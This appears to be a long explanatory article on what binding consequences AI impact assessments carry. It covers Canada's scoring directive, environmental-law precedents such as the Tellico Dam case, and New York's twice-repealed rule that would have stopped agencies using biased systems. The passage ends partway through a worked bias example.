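# When an AI Impact Assessment Forces Change, Suspension or Withdrawal of a System in Use

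## What an AI impact assessment is and what can follow from it

An AI impact assessment is a documented study of how an AI system affects people. The organisation that builds or uses the system usually carries it out, before the system goes into use or while it is running. A typical assessment records what the system does, whom it affects, what data it uses, what could go wrong, and what the organisation intends to do about that. The practice borrows from older ones, especially the environmental impact statements that US federal agencies have had to write since 1970. The European Union's AI Act includes its own version, the fundamental rights impact assessment.

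Rules on these assessments tend to set out in detail how to do one, but only vaguely what happens if the result is bad. Suppose a benefits office finds that its fraud-screening software wrongly flags disabled claimants twice as often as everyone else. The office could repair the software, switch it off until the repair is ready, scrap it, or record the finding and keep using the software unchanged. What the office must do depends on the rule under which it did the assessment. A binding consequence is anything an organisation has to do because of what an assessment found, whether under a law, an order, a contract or a rule of its own. The trigger is the finding that creates that obligation.

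The provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it on or for people, may both have to act on the same finding. A benefits office that buys its software is a deployer. It can stop using the software but may be unable to fix it. An office that writes its own software is both provider and deployer.

### Who does the work, and when

Canada's federal scheme is a convenient example because it has required assessments of new automated decision systems since April 2020 and gives each assessment a numerical score. The *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out the rules. It belongs to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the department that serves the cabinet committee overseeing federal spending and administration. The directive covers systems that make or support an "administrative decision", meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.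 Examples include granting a benefit, admitting a visitor to the country and hiring a civil servant.

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers a system even if it only summarises a file for the officer who decides, or runs on simple hand-written rules with no machine learning. It covers a pilot once the outputs affect real clients. It does not cover a program that only checks whether an applicant is over 18, where the regulation sets that age, because the program replaces nobody's judgment. The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. It does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects the country's taxes, or to national security systems, though the government encourages departments to follow as many of the rules as they can when they use such systems.

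Inside a department, the responsible person is normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program, a senior civil servant. The assessment is an online questionnaire that only people in the department fill in. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official guide to the questionnaire, recommends a team with mixed expertise. Departments must also involve their lawyers from the concept stage, and privacy officials review the result before publication.

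The department completes the questionnaire twice, first at the start of the design phase, when the answers can still shape the project, and again just before launch, to confirm that the answers match the system it built. It publishes the final version on a government website. After that, the department has to review the assessment on a schedule it sets, and whenever the system's function or scope changes. The secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people or score high.

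### From answers to a score

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to manage that risk. The risk questions fall into six areas. Some cover the project and its clients, and others cover the technology, such as whether the algorithm can produce explanations of its outputs or continues to learn while in use. The largest group covers impact, including how long the effects of a decision last and whether they are reversible. Each answer carries points, which add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 for the risk questions and a separate score of at most 77 for the mitigation questions.

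If the mitigation score is at least 80 percent of its maximum, the department deducts 15 percent from the raw impact score; otherwise it deducts nothing. The result is the current score. Its percentage of the maximum determines which of four levels the system falls into: Level I up to 25 percent ("little to no impact"), Level II from 26 to 50 (moderate), Level III from 51 to 75 (high) and Level IV from 76 upwards (very high).

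This invented example shows the arithmetic. A department wants software that reads applications for a disability benefit and recommends approval or refusal. The right-hand column gives the points for its team's answers to the questions.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Invented system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
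| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 28 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **96** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 | 55 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | **62** |

The mitigation score is 62 out of 77, or 80.5 percent, so the deduction applies. Subtracting 15 percent of 96, or 14.4, leaves a current score of 81.6. That is 48.3 percent of 169, which places the system at Level II, moderate impact.

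With one fewer mitigation point, the department would have 61 out of 77, or 79.2 percent, and would lose the whole deduction. The current score would go back to 96, or 56.8 percent, and the same software would be a Level III system with high impact, although its effect on applicants would have changed much less than that.

The department answers the questions about its own project, and where it does not know an answer, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs it to choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is strict on mitigation questions, where an unknown safeguard adds little or nothing to the score, but lenient on risk questions, where an unknown danger is scored as if it were small. As a result, a department that has never checked how its system performs for a particular group could get a better score than one that checked and found a problem.

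The tool's questions and scoring have also changed over time, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group that has followed the Canadian tool. The officials in charge call it a work in progress. Scores from different years are therefore hard to compare. One of the Government of Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for a system that helps sort benefit claims so that officers reach active ones first, shows a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and Level I. The department used an older questionnaire, so the 30 points are not on the current 169-point scale. The consequences listed under the score include "None" for peer review, public notice and analysis of effects on different groups.

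### What a higher score brings

Each level comes with a set of duties. The table gives the main ones as they stood in the version of April 2023.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
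| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

For the invented benefit software, that one mitigation point therefore determines whether a human has to make the final decision on each application and whether the deputy head, the department's top civil servant, has to approve the launch.

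The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials and better testing and monitoring among the changes. The basic design remains, as the current guide to the questionnaire still ties the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement to the level. A consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), indicates the direction of the changes. It would require an assistant deputy minister to approve systems at Levels I and II, which had needed no approval before, and people would have to be able to override a system's decisions even at those levels. Approvals at Levels III and IV would not change.

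None of the duties in the table is a prohibition. A system with the worst possible answer to every risk question and few safeguards scores 100 percent, which is Level IV, and a department may still run it if it finds two reviewers, trains its staff, keeps a human in charge of final decisions and gets the Treasury Board's approval. With good mitigation the same system scores 85 percent, which is still Level IV. But the deduction for mitigation can lower the level of a system with a lower initial score. A system with 149 risk points, or 88 percent of the maximum, drops to just under 75 percent and so to Level III, where the department can approve it without going to the Treasury Board.

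For peer review, the 2023 text requires the department to consult experts and publish their review, or a plain-language summary of it, before launch. The department does not have to follow their advice, so it could publish a damning review, launch the system anyway and still comply. The approval requirement can stop a system, because a deputy head or the Treasury Board can refuse to let it operate. A high score sends the decision to one of them but does not oblige them to refuse. They also make that decision before the system goes into production, when there is the least evidence of how it performs.

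The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has considered banning some uses of automated decision systems outright. Its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that the government's Chief Information Officer define unacceptable uses, with examples including emotion recognition and police action based only on a predicted probability of crime. Such a ban would depend on the type of use, so a department would not need an assessment score to know that it applied. The secretariat meant to put the ban in a companion rulebook, its *Directive on Service and Digital* (2025), but the Chief Information Officer's responsibilities in the October 2025 text do not include defining unacceptable uses.

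### Breaking the rules, and systems older than the rules

A department that skips the assessment or ignores the duties faces consequences, at least on paper. The 2023 text permitted "any measure allowed by the Financial Administration Act" that the Treasury Board found appropriate, and referred to a general compliance framework with separate consequences for institutions and individuals. In the 2024 review, the secretariat proposed deleting this passage, saying the parent policy already covered the matter. Under either version, the penalties are for failing to follow the procedure, so a department that follows it and gets a very bad score has broken no rule.

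The directive applies to systems that a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and the scope guide, which the government updated on the day of the 2025 amendments, keeps that cut-off. An older system comes under the directive only if the department modifies it significantly, for example by upgrading its analytical abilities, applying it to a new group of people or using it for a different service. Routine maintenance and security patches do not count, nor does retraining the model on new data if its capabilities stay much the same. A department could therefore keep a system from 2018 in service indefinitely, retraining it every year, and never have to assess it. The rule also gives the department a small incentive not to improve such a system, since a significant improvement would require an assessment.

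Newer systems have had to meet requirements introduced after they were already in use. After the 2023 amendments, departments had until 25 April 2024 to bring existing systems into line with five requirements, covering explanations to clients, bias testing, data governance, peer review and analysis of effects on different groups. A department that missed the date faced the same general penalties as for any other breach, but the amendments did not require it to switch off the system.

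It is hard to tell from the official record how well departments comply. The secretariat's stated goal in the 2024 review was to "increase and verify departmental compliance", which suggests it was satisfied with neither the level of compliance nor the checks on it. It proposed that, before each system launches, an assistant deputy minister sign a summary of how it meets the directive, and that the secretariat publish a yearly digest of departments' reports. Some version of this seems to have been adopted, because the current guide to the questionnaire refers to two reporting requirements where the 2023 text had one. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's earlier *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* had already considered reforms to peer review and the timing of publication.

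Published impact assessments alone give an incomplete picture of the AI the Canadian government uses. The Government of Canada explains that, to assemble the first version of its public register of AI systems in late 2025, officials drew on published assessments but also on freedom-of-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament. Departments did not necessarily break the rules, since many AI systems fall outside the directive and need no assessment.

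### Five things a bad result can lead to

The consequences of an assessment vary in severity, and those in Canada's scheme are mostly mild. The mildest consequence is that the organisation must publish the finding. The system keeps running as before, though a journalist, a court or an opposition politician may take an interest. The next mildest is that the organisation must explain in writing why it is going ahead despite the finding. This is a little harder to do in bad faith, because somebody has to put their name to the explanation.

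The next step is correction, which means the organisation must change the system or how it uses it, perhaps by retraining the model, limiting it to simpler cases or having a person check every refusal. The system stays in use meanwhile. Under the 2024 Canadian draft, departments would have to record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where staff overrode the system, and then "take corrective actions". The draft set no threshold at which correction would no longer be enough.

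Suspending a system means stopping its use temporarily, with a way to bring it back. If nobody has specified what the organisation must show before restarting the system, the suspension may end as soon as public attention fades, or it may never end. Withdrawal is the last step and permanently ends the system's use or supply. A single rule can combine several of these steps, for example by giving an organisation six months to correct a fault and requiring withdrawal if the fault remains.

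Rules need not always require the strongest step. Where organisations assess themselves, as in Canada, a rule that a bad score ends the project gives the people filling in the form a strong motive to avoid one, and the instruction to mark unknown risks low would make that easy. Suspension can also hurt the people it should protect, if a benefits office has no other way to process claims on time. But a rule whose harshest consequence is publication works only if somebody reads what the organisation publishes and can act on it. Much of the disagreement over impact assessments is about which of these failures is more common, which depends on what organisations do with bad results.

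The two strongest steps arise only for a system already in use, which is much harder to stop than a proposal. An organisation that cancels a proposal loses only a plan. By the time a system is running, the organisation has paid for it, signed a contract for several years, and perhaps moved or dismissed the staff who used to do the work by hand. Other offices have built their own procedures around its outputs, and the public has come to expect its speed. Officials who approved it would have to admit a mistake, and admitting that the system is faulty now casts doubt on every earlier decision it shaped, some of which people may want reopened. Officials are also often swayed by sunk costs, meaning money, time or effort already spent that no later decision can recover, even though these ought not to affect the choice.

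### Four choices behind any such rule

Two rules that provide for suspension can work quite differently in practice. Most of the difference comes from four choices that drafters have to make, knowingly or not.

They have to choose a trigger. It can be a number, such as an error rate above a fixed limit, or a judgment, such as a finding that the risk is unacceptable. Numbers are harder to dispute but easier to manipulate, as the one-point jump between Levels II and III suggests. In Canada the trigger is the score, and it determines only which level's duties apply.

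Someone then has to decide whether the trigger has occurred and what to do about it. In Canada, the department itself decides, together with the deputy head or the Treasury Board for the higher impact levels. Other rules could give the decision to an independent auditor, a regulator or a court. The closer the decision-maker is to the people who wanted the system, the more the pressures on a deployed system affect them.

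Almost every rule has exceptions. Some are built into its scope, like the Canadian exclusion of systems from before April 2020. Others are waivers, official decisions that excuse an organisation from a requirement in a particular case. A Canadian department that cannot meet part of the directive writes down why, gets approval from the assistant deputy minister in charge and its own chief information officer, and sends the request to the Government of Canada Enterprise Architecture Review Board. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sends the same board requests for exceptions from its other digital rules and proposals for large technology investments.

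The remaining choice is who can enforce the result if the organisation does nothing. In Canada that is the Treasury Board, which is part of the same government that runs the systems. The directive requires departments to offer recourse against the administrative decision, so an applicant can contest the refusal of a benefit. But it gives the applicant no way to make the department redo its assessment or stop using the system on other people.

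## Environmental law: a duty to study and a duty to stop

Canada's directive requires departments to study a system but leaves them largely free to use it afterwards. The US National Environmental Policy Act has worked in a similar way since 1970. Before a federal agency builds, funds or approves a project with significant environmental effects, it must write an environmental impact statement that sets out the expected damage and the feasible alternatives. Lawyers call the Act procedural because it governs how the agency reaches its decision but doesn't dictate the outcome. A substantive rule, by contrast, forbids a project if the expected harm is serious enough. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 contains such a rule, and the EU's Habitats Directive contains another, with exceptions. Writers on AI assessments borrow from both models, often without saying which one they are using.

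### A duty to study

A dispute over a ski resort shows how little the procedural duty limits what an agency may decide. In the early 1980s the US Forest Service studied a proposal for a resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington state, and recommended a version with 16 lifts and room for 8,200 skiers at a time. The valley below is the winter range of the state's largest migratory deer herd. The Forest Service thought the resort and the private building it would attract might shrink the herd by 15 percent. The state's game department thought the herd of about 30,000 might lose more than half its animals. The Forest Service reported both estimates and decided to issue a permit, relying on the county and the state for most of the measures to protect the deer.

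An appeals court ruled that the Forest Service needed a worked-out plan for limiting the damage before it could issue the permit. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). It held that an agency has to discuss how it could reduce the harm but does not have to adopt any of the measures, because the Act prohibits "uninformed" action, not "unwise" action. The Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if that meant losing 15, 50 or even 100 percent of the herd, as long as it had studied the matter properly.

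The justices did expect the studies to affect decisions. An agency that must look for harm early may find it before committing money, and publishing the study warns other bodies that can act, such as a county with the power to rezone land. This effect is plausible but hard to measure. Sandy Butte is poor evidence for it because, according to HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington state history, the resort's backers gave up in 1995 for financial and logistical reasons.

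Opponents of projects used the Act more directly by suing over gaps in the study. If a court found the study inadequate, it could hold up the project until the agency wrote a better one. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) made it much harder to delay projects this way. The federal board that licenses railways had approved an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah, after a study of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court cancelled the approval because the study covered too little of the extra drilling and refining that the line would encourage.

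All eight justices who took part disagreed with the appeals court, though only five joined the main opinion. Those five held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, and that courts should defer to the agency on how much detail to include. They added that a court need not overturn an approval because of a deficient study unless there is reason to believe that a fuller one might have changed the agency's decision. They called the Act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". The other three justices reasoned more narrowly that the board did not have to study what oil companies might do, because it had no power to reject a railway on that basis.

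The majority also complained that lawsuits had led agencies to write ever longer studies to protect themselves, and had delayed even wind and solar farms. Congress had already responded in 2023 by limiting impact statements to 150 pages and two years. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review* (2025), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, predicted that the ruling would hamper any later attempt to make the reviews more demanding. An AI law modelled on the Act would therefore share two weaknesses, since the study may change nothing or may cause delays that have little to do with how harmful the project is. The drafter would also have to state what happens when a study is poor, because an American court may now leave the approval in place.

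### Tellico Dam

The Tellico Dam in Tennessee was subject to both kinds of rule. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned corporation, began building it on the Little Tennessee River in 1967 to attract development to the shoreline of a new lake, add to the electricity supply and control floods. In 1972, when the project was at a fairly early stage and TVA had spent about $29 million, opponents obtained a court order halting the work because TVA had not written an adequate impact statement. The halt lasted about 21 months, until a judge found the finished statement adequate. Construction then resumed, because the procedural duty allowed a court to delay the project but not to end it.

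A few months before that order ended, the zoologist David Etnier found an unknown three-inch fish, the snail darter, in the stretch of river that the lake would cover. Four months after the discovery, Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, which required all federal agencies to ensure that their actions did not jeopardise a listed species. In October 1975, when the dam was 70 to 80 percent complete, the Secretary of the Interior listed the fish as endangered, having found that it apparently lived only in that stretch and that the lake would completely destroy its habitat.

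TVA tried to move the fish to another river and told congressional committees that the move was going well. The federal wildlife service and Etnier thought it could take 5 to 15 years to know whether the fish could survive there. Meanwhile, Congress kept funding the dam, and its spending committees wrote in their reports that the Act did not block a project so far along.

A group that included local citizens and a regional association of biologists sued in February 1976. The trial judge accepted that the dam would probably wipe out the fish but refused to stop it. TVA had spent $78 million, and he estimated that about $53 million of that would be lost if the dam never opened. He reasoned that once a project is close enough to completion, a court should not apply a later law to it if the result would be unreasonable. Otherwise, he argued, someone could block a finished dam by finding a rare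 fish the day before the gates closed.

The appeals court reversed his decision in January 1977, holding that the loss of a species does the same harm whether a dam is 50 or 90 percent complete. The judges also pointed out that people may not recognise the harm a project does until construction is well under way. This happens even more often with AI systems, since some errors show up only after a system has processed thousands of real cases. A rule that stopped applying once a project was far enough along would exclude much of the best evidence.

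By the time the U.S. Supreme Court decided the case, as *TVA v. Hill* (1978), Congress had put more than $100 million into the project. The Court ruled against the dam by six votes to three because the Act covered actions that agencies "authorized, funded, or carried out", and closing the gates was such an action. In dissent, Justice Lewis Powell argued that "actions" meant only those an agency was still deciding whether to take. The majority replied that this reading would limit the duty to the planning stage, and that Congress knew how to write such a law because it had done so in the National Environmental Policy Act.

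The history of the statute supported this reading. An earlier law told agencies to protect species only as far as was practicable and consistent with their main purposes, and Congress deliberately dropped such qualifications in 1973. Congress also expected the new duty to apply to activities already in progress. One of the bill's managers said, for example, that the military would have to change Air Force bombing practice that threatened whooping cranes in Texas.

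The Court held that Congress had treated the value of a species as "incalculable", so a judge could not weigh even $100 million against it, and that judges had no authority to do that weighing anyway. Its reasoning was narrower than people sometimes assume, because it did not argue that past spending is irrelevant to a sensible decision. The plaintiffs disputed the $53 million figure, citing government auditors who thought the real loss could be considerably smaller. The Court declined to settle the point because no figure would have changed the outcome. The yearly funding did not amount to permission either, since legislators who vote for a budget may assume that the agency will spend it lawfully.

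Congress responded within months, amending the Act in late 1978 to set up a committee of senior officials who could exempt a project if it had no reasonable alternative and its benefits clearly outweighed those of the other options. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. Charles Schultze, a committee member and President Carter's chief economic adviser, pointed out that the dam's benefits would not cover even the remaining cost of finishing it. The Court had said that weighing the dam's costs against its benefits in this way was not the Court's role.

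The dam still went into operation. According to EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Protects the Snail Darter*, Senator Howard Baker and other Tennessee lawmakers got it exempted from the Act through a provision attached to a 1979 spending bill. TVA closed the gates that November. Biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers, and the government later reclassified the species from endangered to threatened.

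The binding rule was at least partly effective, because it kept a nearly finished dam closed for more than two years even though its owner wanted to open it and committees kept funding it. Several features made this possible. The Interior Department, rather than TVA, made the decisive finding, and nobody challenged it in court. The question of whether the fish would survive in still, silty water was narrow enough to answer. Any person could also sue to enforce the Act. The dam's supporters could open it only by having Congress change the law for that one project, whereas the Forest Service could approve the ski resort under existing law.

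### A prohibition with a way out

Under Article 6(3) of the EU's 1992 Habitats Directive, national authorities may approve a plan or project likely to have a significant effect on a protected natural site only after establishing that it will not harm the site's integrity. In a 2004 case about cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea, the EU's Court of Justice held that no reasonable scientific doubt about this may remain. Uncertainty therefore counts against the project, which is the opposite of Canada's rule for unknown risks.

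Article 6(4) allows a project to go ahead despite a negative assessment if there are no alternatives and there are "imperative reasons of overriding public interest", which can be social or economic. The government must then compensate for the damage, for instance by creating habitat elsewhere, and tell the European Commission. Fewer reasons are allowed where the site has the most endangered habitats or species.

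The directive mostly applies to approvals, but it can also reach activities already under way when their approval comes up for renewal. The cockle fishers had worked the Wadden Sea for years under annual licences, and the Court of Justice treated each new licence as a new project that needed its own assessment. A time limit on permission to use an AI system could have the same effect. The deployer would have to show at each renewal that the system still met the standard. Otherwise the permission would expire without anyone having to act to stop the system.

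### Should a bad AI assessment be binding?

Supporters of binding results fear that an assessment without consequences becomes paperwork. *Assembling Accountability* (Moss and colleagues, 2021) treats accountability as a relationship in which an outside body can question an organisation, judge its answers and attach consequences to them. A published score that nobody can act on does not meet that description. Reisman and colleagues (2018), whose AI Now Institute report helped bring the idea of algorithmic impact assessments into public policy, wanted agencies to open their systems to outside researchers. They also wanted affected people to be able to challenge an agency that left a harmful use uncorrected, which is less than an automatic ban but gives people a way to act on a bad finding.

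Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, explains why assessments in private companies are likely to become paperwork. Only the company has the information and expertise to assess its system, so any rule leaves it considerable discretion, which it will use under pressure to make a profit and avoid liability. Selbst still thinks the assessments are worth having. One aim is to make developers consider harm early, which he expects to be difficult in the short term. The other is to produce records that regulators and lawmakers can learn from. These records are useful even if compliance is patchy, because the public knows that these systems can do harm but not which design decisions cause it.

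This is a good reply as far as future policy is concerned, but it is less help to a claimant whom a system is wrongly flagging today. It also depends on the records being kept honestly.

Opponents of binding results also worry most about honesty, because an automatic shutdown gives whoever writes the assessment a motive to find no problems. A company could test fewer groups, choose a lenient measure or have its lawyers edit the text, and Selbst's account of corporate incentives suggests that many would. The rule might then produce fewer shutdowns than intended and worse records than a purely procedural rule would.

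The Tellico case suggests that somebody other than the owner should make the finding. TVA's own reports on the fish were consistently optimistic, but the Interior Department made the finding, and it did not depend on TVA for business. An outside assessor has to be independent in practice. Selbst doubts that commercial assessors would be, since they would depend on the industry for their income and would want a reputation for being easy to work with.

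Another objection is that the methods are too uncertain to justify a ban. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf and colleagues (2021) say that the standard for an adequate assessment is contested and shaped by unequal power, and they worry that the "impact" an assessor measures can differ from the harm people suffer. Environmental law has had similar trouble. US rules once required agencies that lacked important information to analyse the worst case. The government dropped the requirement in 1986, after critics pointed out that one can always imagine a worse case by adding another variable, and a risk expert told the government that nobody knew how to do such an analysis. A biased AI system may also be less biased than the officials it replaced, and Selbst notes that for many uses nobody knows whether it is.

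These are good reasons not to attach a ban to an overall score like Canada's, but they are weaker objections to a narrow trigger. An office with decent records can check whether a fraud model wrongly flags disabled claimants twice as often as others, even if people disagree about how large a gap is tolerable. New York State has tied an automatic stop to a finding of bias in its agencies' systems. The Habitats Directive instead settles in advance who bears the uncertainty, but applying that rule strictly to AI could block many useful systems along with the harmful ones.

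The remaining objection is that officials should decide whether to switch off a system. Switching off a benefits system affects budgets, waiting times and staff, and officials who answer to a minister or to voters are supposed to weigh those effects. The European Law Institute, an independent association of lawyers that drafts model legislation, takes this position in its *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022). Under the rules, an assessment "results in a report and not a licence", and the public authority keeps its discretion to use the system.

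The model rules attach a demanding procedure to that discretion. For a high-risk system, an independent board of experts audits the authority's report and can inspect the source code, examine the training data and test the system. A supervisory authority appoints the experts, who must have no links to the supplier or the user. The public then has at least 30 days to comment, and the authority must publish a reasoned final opinion that takes account of the criticism. It must review the system after six months in use and every two years after that, or sooner if unexpected harm appears. In an emergency, it may start using the system before assessing it, but must then begin the assessment immediately.

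The supervisory authority can also have a system stopped, through a court or a binding order, if the user has ignored its recommendation, but only where the user failed to carry out or repeat the assessment properly. An authority that uses a system and hides evidence of its bias therefore risks losing the system, while one that publishes the evidence and explains why it is carrying on does not. This rule protects honest reporting and gives procedural failures more serious consequences than US courts now do. It also lets an authority keep using a system that its own assessment has shown to be harmful, unless another law forbids it.

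Defenders of the official's discretion must explain why the people who bought the system should have it. Experiments on sunk costs give some reason to doubt that those people are the best judges of whether to continue. Tellico also weakens the claim that a binding rule takes decisions away from elected politicians. The appeals court described its order as preserving the status quo so that the other branches of government could consider the alternatives, and the rule determined what happened to the dam until Congress decided.

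An intermediate view is that consequences should increase with the severity of the finding and that an outside body should impose them. A minor fault might bring only a deadline for repair, and a serious one immediate suspension. The proposals of Moss and colleagues and Reisman and colleagues are closest to this view, since they give outsiders a role without requiring a ban after every bad finding. A graded rule gives organisations less to lose by admitting a small fault, which should encourage honesty. One weakness is that people continue to suffer the harm until the fault is repaired. Another is that exceptions can return the decision to the organisation if it can excuse itself, as US federal agencies can by granting waivers.

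An outside body also needs to see the system. The European Law Institute would let its supervisory authority demand all the information it needs from users and suppliers, including trade secrets. The comparison with Tellico holds only if an outside body has such a power, because anyone could search the rivers of Tennessee for snail darters, but an outsider who wants to know how a company's model treats disabled claimants has to get the data from the company or its customer.

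## New York State: a biased result ends the system's use

New York's legislature has twice passed a rule much stricter than anything in Canada's directive. If an assessment found that an agency's software produced "discriminatory or biased outcomes", the agency would have had to stop using both the software and any information it had produced. Both times, the state repealed the rule before it took effect. As of 5 December 2026, New York therefore has no rule that automatically ends a system's use, although online copies of the statute suggest otherwise.

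### Two enactments and two repeals

The clause first appeared in a bill from the 2023–24 session, the New York State Senate's *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act (LOADinG Act)* (2023), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024. The act, which covered state agencies, required a human to keep reviewing software that helped decide matters such as unemployment benefits or child care assistance. It also protected state employees from losing work to such software. Section 403 required impact assessments and ended with the stop clause. It was due to take effect a year after signing.

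New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon amend it through a second act, called a chapter amendment. The Times Union (2025) reported that Hochul called changes necessary in her statement approving the LOADinG Act. The chapter amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 822*, became law on 14 February 2025. According to Byte Back's newsletter article *New York LOADinG Act Amended*, it removed the human review and the impact assessments. It instead required state agencies to publish lists of the software they used for employment decisions, and the state to keep an inventory of its AI systems. The Senate's online copy of section 403, *Impact assessments*, is marked "Effective and Repealed July 1, 2025".

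Kristen Gonzalez, the bill's sponsor in the Senate, tried again in April 2025. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 7599-C* (2025), put an almost identical clause into a new section 503 and extended it to local government. Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, according to *NY S07599* (2025) on the legislative tracker LegiScan. Section 503 was to take effect one year later, on 19 December 2026. An early online copy, the New York State Senate's *Impact assessments* (2025), gives 12 December 2026, which doesn't fit the signing date.

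The discrepancy no longer matters, because another chapter amendment followed within weeks and repealed the article that contained section 503 (New York State Senate, *S. 8831*, 2026, section 1). According to PRIA's tracker page *New York S 8831*, both houses passed the bill on 21 January 2026, with one senator voting against, and Hochul signed it on 13 February. BillTrack50's *NY S08831* (2026) gives the same signing date.

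The repeal takes effect on the same date as the 2025 act. The amendment also deleted the one-year delay, so that date has passed. Even if the old delay still applied, the clause and its repeal would both take effect on 19 December 2026, so the clause would never operate.

The amendment also makes the rest of the 2025 act expire on 1 July 2028, which causes confusion. The New York State Senate's *Automated Decision-making In Government Agencies* (2026), part of its online code, still listed section 503 two weeks after the repeal, with the note "Repealed July 1, 2028". Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 503*, a copy on a free legal website, reproduces the full clause with the same note. A reader of either page could easily conclude that the clause binds agencies until mid-2028, but the act itself prevails over a website's version of it. Whoever compiled the code seems to have applied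 the expiry date and overlooked the repeal.

The law now mostly requires disclosure. State agencies must list their employment software, and local bodies and public universities must do so "to the extent feasible". The inventory and the job protections also remain. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to public bodies, but anyone who relies on it must prove a case, whereas the repealed clause required an agency to act on its own finding.

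### Which agencies and tools the clause covered

The 2024 version applied only to state agencies, while the 2025 version covered nearly every public body in New York, including counties, cities, villages, school districts, the state and city universities, public authorities, and police and fire districts.

It applied to software that used algorithms or AI to "automate, support, or replace" human decisions. The word "support" meant that software was covered even if an official made the final decision. Spreadsheets, spellcheckers and similar basic software were exempt, as were tools for internal tasks such as ordering office supplies. Employment software was also exempt and had its own disclosure rule. But that rule covered only tools that "materially" automated or replaced an employment decision, so section 503 might still have applied to a program that only advised a recruiter.

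A drafting error created a larger gap. In the first print of the New York State Senate's *S. 7599* (2025), section 502 banned software from benefit decisions and other important decisions unless a human kept reviewing it. Section 503 then required an assessment of any tool "permitted under" section 502. Legislators later replaced the ban with a duty to publish a list of tools, but left the cross-reference in place. The final section 503 therefore referred to a permission that no longer existed, and on its face required assessments only for tools under human review. An agency with a fully automated tool could have argued that it did not have to assess it, and without an assessment nothing could trigger the requirement to stop using the tool.

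The act was also unclear about older systems, because it set no date for the first assessment of a tool already in use. An agency "seeking to utilize or apply" a tool had to assess it and send the result to the governor and legislative leaders at least 30 days before using it. The agency then had to reassess the tool every two years and before any change that might alter its effects. A separate provision required agencies to tell the legislature about existing tools and whether anyone had assessed them, which suggests that legislators expected some to have no assessment.

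### What the wording left out

The clause did not define "discriminatory" or "biased". The "or" between them suggests that an outcome could be biased without being discriminatory, but nothing indicated how large a difference had to be to count. Read literally, the clause could have ended the use of a statewide system over a tiny gap affecting one group. It might also have ended the use of a tool that correctly approved more disabled than non-disabled people for a disability benefit. The assessment had to test for discrimination by race, sex, disability, lawful source of income and several other characteristics, but not by age.

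The clause also gave the agency no time to repair the tool and didn't let anyone grant a waiver. The US federal rule, by contrast, gives agencies a deadline to comply before they must stop. The New York clause applied "notwithstanding" any other law, so an agency couldn't have justified continued use by citing a statutory deadline for paying claims.

This strictness is hard to reconcile with another part of section 503, which required the assessment to outline "mitigations for any identified performance differences" between groups. If every difference meant an immediate stop, there would be little left to mitigate. To give effect to both provisions, a court might have held that an agency could correct ordinary differences and had to stop only for those serious enough to count as bias. That reading is sensible, but it would have let the agency decide which differences were serious, restoring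 the discretion that the stop clause seemed to remove.

The ban on using information covered what a system had produced before it was found biased. If a fraud-screening tool flagged a claimant in January and an assessment found the tool biased in March, the agency could not have relied on the flag at a hearing in April. But the clause did not reopen a refusal from February, and it gave the claimant no right to be told about the finding. Taken literally, the ban also stopped the agency's engineers from studying the tool's past outputs to find out what had gone wrong.

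It is also unclear whether the stop was a suspension or a withdrawal, because the clause had no procedure for restarting a tool. An agency could probably have changed the software, assessed the new version and put it into use if that assessment found no bias. The same people would then have decided both that the tool had to stop and that it could be used again.

The agency could do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it, and at least one person responsible for the human review of the tool had to sign it. The finding therefore had a named author, but that person could be an official whose daily work depended on the tool. Under a similar rule, TVA would have made the finding about its own dam at Tellico.

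### One gap, several answers

An invented example shows how much the result depended on the assessor's choice of test. An agency uses software to screen 10,000 applications for a housing grant. The software approves 6,400 of 8,000 applicants from group A (80 percent) and 1,440 of 2,000 from group B (72 percent). If it had approved group B at group A's rate, 160 more people would have received the grant.

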